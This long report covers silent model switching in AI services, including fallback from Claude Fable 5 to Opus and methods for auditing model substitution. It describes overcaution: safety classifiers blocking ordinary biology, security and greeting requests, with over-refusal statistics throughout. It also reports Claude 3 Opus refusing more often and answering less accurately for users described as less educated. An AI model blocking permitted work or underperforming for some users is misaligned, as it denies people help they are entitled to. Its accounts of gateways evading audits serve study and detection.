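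The shortage of memory cases is weak evidence that they are rare. A person who sees a fallback after an innocent question will probably blame a badly tuned classifier, as most people did in June, and may not remember what Claude has stored about them. Finding the cause would take a deliberate comparison, such as sending the same harmless message in ten new conversations, five with memory on and five with it off. If memory made no difference and five of the ten conversations fell back, the chance that all five would be the ones with memory on is 1 in 252. A single attempt with each setting would show much less, because classifiers make some mistakes unpredictably.

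### Why a low average can hide a serious problem

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives a launch average of less than 5% of sessions. This average is not reassuring, because the risk differs between users. Those with a trigger in their memory or connected data face it in session after session. Claburn asked the company for more detailed figures on refusals and got no immediate answer.

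Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions, and every session has an independent 4% chance of a fallback. Each person has a 0.96^10, or about 66.5%, chance of seeing no fallbacks. About 335 people therefore see at least one, and most of them see exactly one, which they might find odd and then ignore.

Now suppose that 40 of the 1,000 people have text in their accounts that always triggers the classifier, and that nothing else triggers it. Those 40 see a fallback in all ten sessions and can hardly use the model they selected, while the other 960 never see one. Both examples have 400 fallbacks in 10,000 sessions, so the company would report the same 4% average.

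The second example would also produce fewer complaints, since only 40 people have anything to complain about and the other 960 may doubt them. If one of the 40 asks a friend to try the same message, it works normally for the friend, so the first person seems mistaken even though both are describing what they saw.

Real use probably falls between the two, and some evidence suggests that blocks are concentrated in certain subjects. In the 120-question test, the overall block rate was 36%, but the rate was zero in some subjects and 100% in one. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that the model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that covers many academic fields. The writer of the blog rentierdigital.xyz counted 42 requests over four days, 29 of which Fable 5 had not answered. Every session that involved login systems or a security audit produced a flag,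 and no writing or planning session did.

Those 29 answers may come from fewer than 29 mistakes by the classifier, because Claude stays on the weaker model after a fallback. An average per session can mislead for this reason too. If a person sends 20 messages, the session falls back on the second and the person never changes the model in the menu, Opus writes 19 of the 20 answers, but the session adds only one to the company's count.

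When Anthropic described its hidden weakening of answers about AI development, it estimated both the share of traffic and the share of organisations affected, which shows that it can report how concentrated such effects are. For memory and connected data, the equivalent would be the share of users who see a fallback in, for example, more than half of their sessions. That figure would distinguish the two examples.

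### The August biology update

In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" about biology. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* reports that the classifiers had by then stopped a botanist's calculations about photosynthesis. An immunologist had also complained that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger one. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier. In the company's own tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85%.

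Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The original classifier had a wide safety margin, meaning it also blocked requests that were very probably harmless. To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should allow and block. The company consulted internal and external experts, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them.

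Users could now expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or biology coursework, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. Anthropic argued that good and bad uses are hard to separate in these fields. It gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Either a drug company or a poisoner could ask for help studying such a toxin.

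According to noqta.tn (2026), total fallbacks on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, fell by 67%. If biology fallbacks on the site also fell by 85% and the other kinds stayed the same, biology would have caused about 79 of every 100 fallbacks before the update (67 divided by 0.85). About 33 would remain afterwards, including about 12 for biology. Most of the fallbacks that ordinary users saw over the summer would then have come from one badly tuned classifier.

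The 85% figure measures fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining biology fallbacks are false positives or how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier misses. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no rate. By September the company listed biology among the subjects on which its classifiers made the fewest mistakes, a large change from a classifier that blocked every high-school biology question in a test.

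How much the update helps people with triggering text in memory probably depends on the text. A stored line about working as a nurse should now be less likely to trigger a fallback, because the new boundary permits clinical questions, but a line about working in virology still names a restricted subject. A virologist who saw a fallback in most sessions before August might see almost as many afterwards, even though the average had fallen by 85%. The update may have helped Famulare, since disease statistics are very different from designing a molecule, but Anthropic's announcement discusses what users ask and does not mention tool names or memory.

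### Account trust signals

Anthropic also says it is trying to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", among other measures. The choice of model would then depend on the user's account as well as on what the model reads, so two people could send identical messages, with identical memories, and get answers from different models.

Anthropic does not list the signals. They might include the account's age, payment history or earlier flags, but these are guesses. It is also unclear whether the signals already affect every decision or are part of work still in progress, because Anthropic mentions them in a sentence about continuing improvements.

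Information about an account could prevent many mistakes when a classifier can't tell from the words alone whether a request is legitimate. A request for help with a penetration test, for example, is normal from a security company but suspicious from an account opened an hour ago with a stolen card. Account information could particularly help with memory, since a user who has mentioned virology for a year without asking for anything dangerous is probably safer than their stored text would suggest.

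The disadvantage is that users can't inspect the result. ChatGPT users can look up their account's age category and try to correct it, but Anthropic describes no comparable way to see how much it trusts an account or to challenge a poor assessment. A user can report a wrongly blocked request with "Send feedback", but that only addresses how the classifier read the request, and the user may not know that the account's history contributed. Trust signals also make a fallback harder to investigate, because a friend who tries the same message may have a different level of trust, which neither of them can see.

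### Verification as a way around the classifiers

Specialists whose security work has a legitimate defensive purpose have a more explicit route, the Cyber Verification Program. Organisations that were already using Opus 4.8 through the programme can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. In autumn 2026 it did not yet cover Opus 5.5, so a security team that wanted fewer interruptions had to stay on an older model.

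In August, Anthropic wrote that researchers in biology and chemistry would "still be limited to our Opus-class models". It said it was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research, with safeguards that permit more biology work.

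The programmes matter more with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, through the two programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded. Anthropic wrote its detailed rule about memory and connectors for Fable 5 and 5.1. The rule presumably also applies to Fable 5.2, since it keeps the same kinds of safeguards and Anthropic has announced no exception for stored text.

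Verification suits a laboratory that needs help with restricted work every day, but it fits the problem of memory and connected data less well because many of the people affected don't want such help. The Institute for Disease Modeling might well qualify for the life sciences programme, but Famulare's complaint was that he could not say hello. A retired virologist planning a holiday has the same difficulty and no organisation to apply through. A check that gives less weight to old memories when the request is plainly about something else would serve that person better.

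### Worse answers without a switch

Information about a user can also affect an answer when no classifier is involved. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on questions about science and common misconceptions. They gave the models short descriptions of the person asking, varying the person's education, command of English and country of origin.

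The models tended to answer less accurately when the user was described as having less education or weaker English, and the effect was larger when the description combined the two. Claude 3 Opus also refused nearly 11% of questions from users described as less educated and not native speakers of English, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. The questions were the same in each case, so more sensitive subjects can't explain the difference.

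The same model answers throughout, and nobody has deliberately lowered its quality, so this is neither a switch nor hidden weakening. The model probably learned from human writing, and from people's ratings of its answers, to treat some kinds of people differently. To the user, the result still resembles a downgrade, and the service gives no notice because it has no event to report.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about memory. The descriptions were short and prominent, while a service may add a stored detail about someone's schooling among many others, where it could have less influence. All three models are also several generations old. Newer models may have lost the tendency or may show it less obviously, and the 2024 figures don't show which. A fair test of a current service would compare the same account with memory on and off, using questions with known answers, and would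 check the model label each time to rule out a fallback as the cause of any difference.

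## Testing which model answered and how much was lost

Few people run a controlled comparison when an answer disappoints them. Most judge which model answered by the quality of the answer or ask the assistant, and neither method is reliable.

### Why impressions mislead

Users can get several bad answers in a row by chance, even when the model hasn't changed. If a model answers 10% of requests badly and a million users each send three requests, about 1,000 of them will get three bad answers. Those users would have good reason to suspect a switch, though none took place.

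Users can also be right that a service has become worse but wrong about the cause. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and said the API was unaffected. One change was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or less. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem, but broader tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after introducing it.

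A user who checked the model label during those four days would have seen the correct name. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models. An instruction to write less is hidden weakening only if the provider knows it will make the answers worse.

### Asking the model for its name

A model can often give its own name correctly only because the service includes it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. In a forum thread called *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, the makers of Cursor, a code editor, denied ever swapping a model that a user had picked. They said newer Claude models had learned from text about older ones and could give an older name when no system prompt corrected them. Users had seen the same mistake when they used Anthropic's API directly, without Cursor, which supports this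 explanation.

Users of Antigravity, Google's coding program, had a similar argument in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*. One participant thought the answer was too specific to be a guess because it included the full technical name, "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". But a model can also learn a full technical name from its training text, so the detail adds little evidence about which model answered.

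Technical data from the server is better evidence of which model responded than the model's own answer, though it can still be wrong. Such data exposed ChatGPT's emotional routing in September 2025. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic's *Model usage attribution issues* reported that the company had counted some users' Sonnet usage as Opus usage. Anthropic fixed the problem within about 90 minutes of announcing it and reset everyone's usage limits.

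### Perplexity's mislabelled answers

Perplexity is an AI search service whose subscribers can choose among models from several companies. In another *Ask HN* post on Hacker News, from August 2025, a user accused Perplexity of cheating. The user had asked the selected models to identify themselves, and with OpenAI's o3 selected, the answer mentioned GPT-4o. A commenter replied that nobody can determine the model this way.

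A better reason for suspicion was that the answers were so poor they seemed to come from a tiny model. The user had also put the same questions to ChatGPT and Sonnet, but the comparison was not conclusive, because Perplexity adds material from its own search system and the same model can answer differently when given different text.

A more serious dispute began in early November, when Pro subscribers said that Perplexity was sending requests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking to cheaper models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2 Flash, while the app still displayed the name they had selected. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, responded to them personally and attributed the problem to a bug, according to remio's *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*.

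In a separate article, remio called the downgrades deceptive. The evidence doesn't establish that, because a subscriber would get a cheaper model under the name of a more expensive one whether the cause was a bug or a deliberate attempt to save money. The company's internal records could show whether it was deliberate. The dispute gives users a reason not to treat a label as proof of which model answered.

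### Anthropic's misrouting fault in 2025

Anthropic's misrouting fault in August 2025 is a useful test case because the company later published what had gone wrong. On 5 August, it began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens at once. According to the company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

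On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. This is far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each user sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

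However, the routing was "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too. Some people therefore got a long run of worse answers while others got none. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests also depended on how people reached Claude. It never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Before publishing these figures, Anthropic said in a status notice that the fault had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). That was a fair description for most of August, but readers could not tell from it that nearly a third of Claude Code users had encountered the problem.

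Two other faults made the pattern harder to recognise. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes stopped the model from choosing the most probable next word, and it occurred so unpredictably that the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change. Users' impressions, taken together, were a better sign of the decline than the company's benchmarks, but they did not show its cause.

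McAllister says that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that the bugs alone caused the decline. The misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4, but on servers configured for something else. Anthropic had therefore neither switched users to another model without telling them nor secretly weakened the one they were using.

### Comparing large numbers of answers

Because a model's answers vary by chance, researchers collect many of them. They need a trusted source for the model and a suspect endpoint, which is an address where software sends requests for a named model.

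One method, Model Equality Testing, compares the distribution of answers from a trusted endpoint with that from a suspect one. The auditor sends the same prompts to both many times and calculates how much the two sets of answers differ. The auditor then estimates the probability of a difference that large if one model had written both sets, and raises an alarm if it is below a limit such as 5%. For example, if the prompt asks for a random digit and the trusted endpoint answers "7" in 60 of 100 attempts but the suspect does so in only 25, chance is not a plausible explanation. The test doesn't identify the other model.

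Fingerprinting tries to identify which model answered. A program called LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions that different models tend to answer in characteristic ways. It converts the answers into numbers and compares them with the numbers for stored answers from known models. The known model with the closest match is the most likely source.

*KBF* (2026) uses a different kind of fingerprint, based on which numerical facts a model can recall at the edge of its knowledge. Its developers tested it on 16 endpoints from eight model families. When they recorded the trusted answers, they fixed the company supplying each model and disabled fallback to keep a switch from putting another model's answers into the reference.

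In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested the first two methods on six endpoints they had built, three of which secretly used a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. It misses more because a substitute that writes much like the original produces a similar distribution of answers.

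### Why 45.8% of tested endpoints failed

Zhang and colleagues then applied the methods to "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven of the 24 (46%) failed the fingerprint check. Another three matched the advertised model but gave answers unusually far from its normal ones.

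LLMmap has a false-alarm rate of 3%, so if it tested 24 endpoints that all served the advertised model, it would wrongly flag fewer than one on average. Its known errors therefore don't explain 11 failures. At two of the resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

These results concern resellers, not ChatGPT, the Claude app or other large consumer services. The researchers excluded the developers' own APIs and OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models and discloses where it sends them. They also did not extend the 45.83% figure to the other 14 resellers.

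A failed check also doesn't always mean a downgrade. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a model that was newer or larger than the advertised one. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A service can pass the fingerprint check and still answer poorly. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's official API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the check identified all three endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cause is unknown, and it is odd that three separate businesses had such similar low scores.

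How much quality a user loses when a model is substituted also depends on the task. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In direct tests, the two models scored almost the same on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (44.61% for GPT-4o-mini and 42.93% for Qwen), but on competition mathematics GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44% and Qwen 3.33%. A customer who checked the service with a few science questions would probably not have noticed the substitution.

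The right model can answer badly if its request is passed on with errors. Gateways often convert requests from one company's format to another's. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of sending artificial requests through six configurations of widely used conversion software. In 127 of 685 completed conversions (18.5%), the software silently changed something it could have preserved, such as who had given an instruction or whether a tool had failed.

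When the researchers tested one such change, removing the notice that a tool had failed, two Gemini models went from behaving as required in all 30 trials to doing so in none. The 18.5% figure applies to the test requests, not everyday traffic, and nobody has shown that faulty conversion caused the MedQA results. Still, it is a possible explanation to rule out before accusing a gateway of substituting a model.

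### How IRIS estimates the diverted share

A gateway could also divert only some requests, leaving most answers genuine. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a method meant to estimate the share of requests diverted. As evidence that substitution happens, the paper cites the 45.8% finding and GateScope, an audit that recorded silent downgrades and billing discrepancies at live gateways.

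IRIS asks for short random strings, such as eight digits or 16 zeros and ones. Language models are poor at producing random strings, and each has its own habits. One might favour certain openings, while another alternates too regularly. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor collects strings from a trusted copy of the advertised model and from models that might replace it.
2. A program describes each string with 179 measurements, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs are. A classifier learns to estimate the probability that the advertised model wrote the string.
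3. The auditor sets a threshold that few genuine strings cross. A string so untypical that it crosses the threshold is called a "tell".
4. From these samples, the auditor calculates how many requests the audit needs, before contacting the suspect endpoint.
5. The auditor sends that number of requests to the suspect endpoint and counts the tells.

Let a be the share of tells among the advertised model's strings, q the share among the substitute's, and f the share among the strings in the audit. If the gateway diverts a share e of its requests, then f = (1 − e) × a + e × q, so e = (f − a) / (q − a). For example, if 5% of the advertised model's strings and 65% of the substitute's are tells, and the auditor finds 23%, the estimated diverted share is 0.18 / 0.60, or 30%.

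If the auditor doesn't know which model was substituted, q is unknown. Assuming that every substituted string would be a tell gives the lowest possible estimate, here 0.18 / 0.95, or about 19%.

The researchers tested this on 17 models through OpenRouter and created the diversions themselves. For a typical pair of models, they needed about 64 requests to reliably separate a 5% diversion from honest service, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and eight for 40%. Those figures measure how well the method ranks honest and diverted samples against each other. An auditor must decide about a single endpoint, which is harder. The audit performed as follows with a fixed 80 requests.

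| Share of requests diverted | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

Even these results leave out the hardest comparisons. The table covers 218 of the 272 possible pairings. In the other 54, the advertised model's output patterns were not distinctive enough for IRIS, often because the two models were closely related. This omission matters for consumer services because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic normally replace one of their own models with another.

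IRIS can also detect differences that are not substitutions. The researchers compared 15 pairs of companies that offered the same open model through OpenRouter, and could tell the two companies apart in 14 of the pairs. Some of the companies stored the model's numbers less precisely, and others ran it with different software. IRIS is not designed to detect changes in reasoning effort, although they sometimes trigger an alarm. A provider that reduced the selected model's reasoning effort might therefore pass the audit.

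A dishonest gateway could try to recognise the test and use the advertised model only for that. The researchers trained a simple text classifier that caught all 13 obvious requests for random strings and three of four disguised ones. They suggest asking an ordinary question and requesting a few random digits at the start of the answer, which would make the test harder to distinguish from normal use. They also cite GhostPrint, which showed that a gateway can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

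### How many requests an audit needs

Suppose a tester sends 60 requests to a service that diverts each one independently with a probability of 5%. The chance that all 60 reach the selected model is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the chance that at least one is diverted is about 95%. On average, three of the 60 would be diverted.

Auditors are much more likely to receive a diverted answer than to recognise it. By the same calculation, 80 requests have a 98% chance of returning at least one diverted answer, yet the IRIS audit raised an alarm in only 11% of such cases. Genuine answers sometimes look unusual too. If 1% of them do, a set of 60 genuine answers has a 45% chance of containing at least one that looks unusual, so an auditor who raised an alarm over a single unusual answer would often accuse an honest service.

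The assumption of independence matters even more. If the service chooses a model once per conversation and the auditor sends all 60 requests in one conversation, the chance of seeing a diversion is 5%, compared with 95% if each request is routed independently. Spreading the requests over six conversations raises it to only about 26%. Anthropic's sticky routing in 2025 behaved somewhat like this per-conversation choice. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated sticky routing with 30% of requests diverted. An 80-request audit detected the diversion every time when the requests were independent, but only 77% of the time when the routing ran in blocks averaging 16 requests.

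### Why a fresh account can miss the problem

An auditor usually opens a new account or uses a bare API connection to keep other factors from affecting the results. But if a service diverts requests based on something in a user's account, the auditor may have no chance of being diverted, whether they send 60 requests or 6,000.

A researcher at the security company Origin reported that their coding agents begin by reading personal notes containing years of security work, and that Fable 5 falls back so often that "it feels like I can barely use Fable". An auditor without those notes could ask the same questions and see no fallback. An auditor without the scientist's connected tools, which may have triggered a fallback after "hello!", could likewise send the same greeting and see none.

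If text triggers the switch, the auditor can copy the same notes, memories and tool names into a test account. If the trigger is tied to the account, such as a record of past flags, the auditor would need help from people who already have accounts. If a service always diverts 5% of its users and never diverts the rest, a random sample of 60 users has a 95% chance of including at least one affected person. The auditor would then have to run further tests in that person's account.

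The reseller audits did not face this difficulty because they tested whether an endpoint supplied the advertised model to any paying customer. A consumer app could pass a similar audit without cheating, and the audit would still miss every user whose saved memory causes a switch.

### How fallback changed Fable 5's benchmark scores

Professional testers had the same problem when they evaluated Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Code recorded each fallback in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Testers who used the API without enabling fallback got refusals instead.

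Testing firms therefore had to decide whether to count Opus's fallback answers in Fable 5's score. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted them, with Opus answering about 8% of the tasks in its index, and ranked Fable 5 first. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

The choice had little effect on the overall Vals index, where it lowered Fable 5's score from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. The 37.62-point difference comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused, which account for about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

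A person using the Claude app would get results close to the higher score, and a developer who had not enabled fallback would get the lower one. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 would have answered without the classifiers, so we can't tell from them how much users lost. The loss on these questions was probably small, because Opus got so many of them right.

Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks, shows how hard the loss is to measure. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus. Switching may not explain the gap. The classifiers flagged tasks by subject, so the two groups contained different tasks, and the flagged ones may have been harder. A proper comparison would give the same tasks to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but independent testers could not use it.

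When BridgeMind re-ran its test of Fable 5 in July 2026, the score dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, an even larger drop than in the GPQA result. The GPQA result shows that scoring rules alone can remove nearly 38 points, so BridgeMind's two totals alone are not evidence that Fable 5 itself had become worse. To interpret them, we would need to know how many tasks fell back to another model, whether those tasks counted as failures, and how Fable 5 scored on the rest.

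### The allegation about Claude Code

Also in July 2026, an analysis of the Claude Code client, the part that runs on the user's computer, led to an allegation that it was hiding switches between models. The allegation contradicts Anthropic's documentation, according to which automatic switching works the same way in Claude Code as in the company's other apps, where users see a notice. The Origin researcher, who had reason to complain, described "a little note in the UI" when Claude Code changed models.

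Neither source rules out a switch without a notice. Client code can show that the program is able to change models or suppress a message, but it can't show which requests will be blocked, because the classifiers that decide this run on Anthropic's servers.

The claim of a hidden switch remains unproven without both a log entry showing that Opus answered and a complete screen recording of the same session showing no notice. Repeating the test on a current version of Claude Code would help distinguish a policy of hiding switches from a temporary fault.

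## What switching does to users' trust

Whether a switch damages trust depends partly on the quality of the replacement's answers and partly on whether users feel deceived. Most of the research concerns people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Their posts show what angry users objected to, but not how many there were. Comparisons of posts from before and after a change are better evidence of its effect. An experiment could also separate the effect of knowing about a switch from the effect of getting a worse answer.

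### What the GPT-4o protesters objected to

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts on X. They came from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then brought it back. Two researchers marked every post for ten themes. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, for example by calling GPT-4o a friend, and about 13% described practical dependence, such as relying on it for work. The split is rough because the codebook lists one-sided emotional bonds, a theme that alone appears in 22% of the posts, under practical dependence.

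Lai also searched the posts for words about lost choice. Only 72 posts (5%) explicitly described OpenAI as taking away a choice or forcing a change on users. The true share is probably higher because the word lists missed some cases. Posts that mentioned lost choice in any form were more likely than the others to include demands for rights, such as consent or a say in decisions (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. Of the 31 posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", 16 included demands for rights.

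Lai concludes that taking away users' choice of model helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because someone who already thinks of model choice as a right would probably use both kinds of language. Users could also see that GPT-4o was gone, so these posts are reactions to a visible, imposed change, not to a silent switch.

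*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a longer study that covers the period when OpenAI was also rerouting emotional conversations. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 15% were mainly about how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether users could trust it, while 8% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to the model's behaviour. Nearly half of the posts made one or more demands.

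| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should disclose, explain or take responsibility for changes | 46% |
| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, including routing | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Provide a fair transition, with notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Compensate users or provide other specific redress | 1% |

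Protesters asked for openness about as often as they asked for GPT-4o itself, if not more often. The order of the top two demands is uncertain because Wu had so far checked the reliability of only one part of the classification, the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. That check used 200 posts and one human reader.

Neither study can estimate how many ChatGPT users felt this way. People who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, and a few very active people wrote many of the posts the researchers read. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts in Lai's sample, and the accounts in Wu's sample averaged about ten posts each.

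*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader source, 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Among requests for help, the share about ChatGPT not working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025. The researchers attribute this rise to users' expectations becoming firmer with experience, though it could also mean that the service had become less predictable. The sample is still not representative, since Reddit's users tend to be young, male and educated, and people mostly post about what seems new or upsetting.

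### Opinion before and after a change

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after model releases, using 668,063 posts about several companies. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic it fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, despite the company's misrouting fault in 2025. The enthusiasm for Claude Code that the paper describes may have outweighed the effect of the fault.

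The study also describes a backlash against GPT-5 followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1. This suggests that anger over an imposed model can fade when its successor is better, although different people may have been posting by then. The study measured how people felt about a model, and someone can like a model without believing what the company says about it.

People who used AI as a companion reacted strongly. *Large Language Lovers*, a 2026 study of AI companionship, found that when GPT-5 came out, posts about model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations, while posts sharing creative work fell by 0.69. By the usual convention, a difference of 0.8 is large.

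An earlier case is better evidence of cause and effect. In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped engaging in erotic roleplay after an order from Italy's data protection regulator. Users who tried it got the reply "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared community posts from before and after the update and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. Because the change followed a regulator's order, a shift in users' mood is unlikely to have caused it.

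*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a later study of 30 disruptions to AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking on Reddit increased immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse when users had little support with the transition. The study measured what people wrote and did not diagnose them. These users had also formed a close bond with a particular character, so the findings are weak evidence of how people react when a smaller model answers a routine question, such as one about a spreadsheet.

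### The nearest experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested switching directly, by giving two random groups the same answers and telling only one group that a weaker model wrote them. The nearest experiment, in Klesel and Messer's *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), tested energy labels. 365 British adults chose between two AI models, one with five stars for performance and one with three, though both were GPT-4o mini. Some participants also saw energy ratings that favoured the three-star model, and 39% of them chose it, compared with 5% of those who saw only the stars.

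Among the 173 participants who saw the energy ratings, those who had chosen the three-star model were less satisfied with it (median rating 5.33, compared with 6.00) and rated its answers lower for quality (5.00, compared with 5.33). Both effects were small to moderate (correlations of 0.26 and 0.27). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning that people who expected a weaker model thought they had got one.

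The participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people who care about energy use might be harder to please. The experiment also measured satisfaction after about ten minutes, not trust built up over months. Nobody was switched away from a model they had chosen.

The effect of expectations probably carries over to switching, so a notice that a less capable model has answered could make an adequate answer seem worse. The effect might be larger when the company imposes the change, because users would resent it as well as expect less, or smaller when users see only a model's name without a star rating.

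Klesel and Messer also cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had a control setting, whether or not the setting worked. A model menu might please users even if the service often overrides their choice. A company that relied on this effect would risk a stronger reaction when users found out.

*Tailored to you* (2026) compared how people responded to a model personalised from memory, a model personalised from a survey, and an ordinary model. Participants found the model with memory less creepy, and they may have been slightly more willing to accept its plausible suggestions (an effect of 0.17 standard deviations). The study does not show how people would react to learning that a stored detail about their job had changed which model answered.

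### Losing confidence in the answers

A switch can damage at least three kinds of trust. Users may doubt the quality of the answers, doubt what the company tells them, or find that they can no longer repeat their own work. In Wu's data, 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o cited trust in the model or the user's relationship with it. This is different from trust in OpenAI, which many of the same people lacked.

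People often judge an answer's reliability by its consistency. In interviews for *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), participants saw several answers to the same factual question. Some said their trust did not fall when the answers differed in structure, because the main point stayed the same. One took ten matching answers as a sign that the model was drawing on a reliable source.

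Consistency can be misleading. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, endorsed an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim. In October 2025, its scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75, so the answers had become much more consistent but also much worse. The average score through the developer interface did not change, and xAI documented no new version. A silent change to the instructions, with no change of model, may have caused the shift on the website.

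A switch can also make users less skilled at getting good answers. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They had settled into regular ways of phrasing requests by their last sessions with GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 they began experimenting again, much as beginners do. These people knew they had changed models. After a silent switch, users might keep using phrasing that no longer works well and blame themselves or the topic for the poor answers.

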